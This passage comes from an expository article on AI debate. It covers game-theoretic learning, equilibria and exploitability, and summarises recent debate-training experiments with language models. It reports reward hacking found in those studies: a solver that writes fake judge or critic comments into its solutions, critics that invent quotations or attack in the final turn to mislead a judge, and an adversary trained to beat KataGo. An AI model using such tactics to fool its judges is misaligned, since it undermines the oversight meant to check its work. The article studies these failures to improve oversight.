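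The multiplicative-weights method reacts more gradually, like the learning rule described earlier for finding short lists of messages. The player picks each message with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor slightly above 1, with larger factors for messages that would have earned more.

If both players use a no-regret method, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Let a be the yes-player's average winnings, and suppose neither player's average regret exceeds ε. No message can earn the yes-player more than a + ε against the no-player's average strategy, because the yes-player's regret would then exceed ε. Likewise, no message from the no-player can hold the yes-player's average strategy below a − ε. The game's value lies between a − ε and a + ε, so each average strategy is within 2ε of optimal.

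With N possible messages, multiplicative weights needs about ln N/(2ε²) rounds, which is also the length of the short lists in one-turn games. For 100-bit messages and ε = 0.05, that is about 13,900 rounds. Going to 200-bit messages multiplies the number of possible messages by about 10³⁰ but only doubles the number of rounds, to about 27,700.

### When a single round is too hard

The number of rounds is manageable, but in each round the method has to update a weight for every possible message, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit messages. Giving the player an oracle that finds the best reply to any mixed strategy doesn't solve this in general. Hazan and Koren (2015) proved in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that even if each best reply takes constant time, approximating the game's value takes about √N steps, where N is the number of possible messages. For 100-bit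 messages, that is roughly 10¹⁵ steps. The algorithm by Fortnow and colleagues described earlier avoids this limit because its NP oracle can also answer questions about the circuit that defines the game.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a stronger oracle, which adds a random bonus to each message's past score before picking the highest-scoring one. The bonuses make the player harder to predict. With one call to this oracle per round, total regret over T rounds grows only as √(T ln N). The paper also gives an algorithm that limits a second kind of regret, which measures how much the player would have gained by replacing one particular message with another every time it came up. Zero-sum games such as debate don't need this second guarantee, which takes about 138,000 oracle calls per round for 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure.

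The analysis counts each oracle call as one step, but answering the call is the hardest part. Finding the best reply among 2¹⁰⁰ messages can be as hard as any problem in NP, and in a long public-move game it can be harder. If the opponent moves at random, finding the best reply is the problem Papadimitriou studied in "Games Against Nature", which is PSPACE-complete.

Longer games with private messages also need more rounds, because the players have far more pure strategies. The formula gives more than 10³² rounds for the earlier case of one-bit answers to 100-bit questions. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for games such as poker, reduces the work by minimising regret separately in each situation a player can recognise, but there are still 2¹⁰⁰ such situations in this case.

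Chen and colleagues tested whether randomness helps in debates between two copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The judge, a third copy, couldn't see the text. They added noise to the scores the debaters saw, let the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. Only the combination produced a statistically significant rise in correct verdicts (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because they tried three variants, and no model learned anything between debates.

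### How exploitable are trained players?

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is half the difference between the most that any yes-player could win against the trained no-player and the least to which any no-player could hold the trained yes-player. It is zero only at an equilibrium. In the example with the four-round cycle, both average strategies are an even mix of A and B. The two values being compared are 0.75 and 0.625, so exploitability is 0.0625.

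*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare ways of training neural networks. Some come from game theory, such as fictitious play, in which each new strategy is a best reply to the average of all earlier ones. Others are policy-gradient methods, which are general reinforcement-learning methods that make actions more likely if they led to better results. Many researchers had dismissed policy gradients for games with hidden information, because two players that learn this way can cycle through strategies without settling on an equilibrium.

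The five test games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each has 6 million to 27 million situations a player can tell apart. In 7,000 training runs, the game-theoretic methods did no better than policy gradients and usually did worse. In direct play, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, PPO, a common policy-gradient method, gained between 0.09 and 0.28 points per game against fictitious play.

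The policy gradient methods that succeeded limited the size of each update and rewarded randomness more strongly than is usual in single-player tasks. This resembles the gradual changes in multiplicative weights. It also has a practical advantage, because developers usually want to use the latest network, while fictitious play and regret minimisation guarantee only that the average of all past strategies approaches equilibrium.

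Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their games are similar, they tested only one method from each game-theoretic family, and every run stopped after 10 million steps. Their games are also small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly in about a minute, which isn't possible for a debate because nobody can search every possible argument. A developer can train new opponents against a debater, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, but this reveals only the weaknesses those opponents find.

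### Chess and Go

On an n-by-n board, Go is PSPACE-hard and chess is EXP-complete. Programs trained by self-play are much stronger than any person at both games on standard boards, but the hardness results don't apply to those boards because their size is fixed.

These programs show that learning can find very good strategies for a game whose general version is intractable, but not that it finds an equilibrium. Newer programs regularly beat older ones, so the older ones can't have been playing optimally. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won nearly all of their games, even though human amateurs could beat it.

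Chess and Go also have a judge that never makes a mistake. A program can win only by reaching a position that is a win under the rules, so self-play can't teach it to mislead the judge.

### Debating before a language model

Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate paper tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. When two players arguing for different digits took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The players searched ahead for good moves instead of learning them, so the experiment tested the game but not whether training finds good strategies for it.

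*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained through self-play. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a text, so they could learn to argue but not to choose better answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both sides. As the solver, it chose its own answer and wrote a solution, and as the critic, it read that solution and argued against it. In both roles, it could reason privately first. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was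 right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

The baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution. A third version didn't use the judge and instead rewarded the solver for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit for the other two. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on questions they hadn't used for training.

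| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

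The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to write comments in its solutions that looked as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

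These results depended on limiting the critic. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks that persuaded the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse but may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a cap, critics used bold type and capital letters and objected to trivial ambiguities. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because attacking them brought more reward.

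Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if the critic is dishonest, as long as the solver improves. Only the solver's first answer is used after training, and the critic is there to challenge that answer.

In the early runs, the first claim failed rather than the third. Training found a better strategy for the critic, which was to persuade the judge whether or not the solution was right. More effective training would probably have found this strategy sooner, whereas the word limit helped by changing the game.

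Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled by matching solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run. From about 40% of the way through, neither side improved consistently, and they saw no clear cycles. This doesn't establish an equilibrium, because every opponent came from the same run and may have missed the same strategies. The critic may have had room to improve. When they trained it separately using the known answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but only slowly got better at convincing the judge of the truth.

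The problem was worse with a weaker judge, which had its private reasoning turned off and its replies limited to 50 words. Critics easily misled this judge by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, early tests showed no benefit from a reply.

### Does the critic have to learn?

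*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with smaller open models, in which the judge got worse during debate training. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In some debates it first agreed with the solver and then attacked in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

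Both can happen at once because the training method compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions usually lose, but they get a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. With the weaker of two judges, debate produced better solvers than training without a critic, though not as good as training on known answers. Wells and colleagues showed only one run of each kind and put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

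*RLAC* (2026), by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, uses a different design that removes the critic's incentive to bluster. The critic named one fact in a biography that was probably wrong, and a separate program checked it against Wikipedia. The critic won only if the fact was wrong. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies got 88.9% of its facts right, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every fact. Training took about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. The design is close to the games in the theorems, where the players narrow a dispute to one point that the judge can settle. However, it needs a reliable way to check that point, and the test covered biographies of only 50 people.

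Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn. Wu and colleagues found that critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than the baseline without a critic. But Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may outperform a trained one. Kenton and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by picking the best of several attempts. In that experiment, adding a critic made verdicts more accurate, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

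Even without training, critics don't always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings on programming and visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

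If fixed critics work as well as critics that keep learning, the benefit comes from showing the judge objections, and theorems about equilibrium explain little of it. If critics do have to keep learning, developers also need a judge that stays reliable as the critics become more persuasive.
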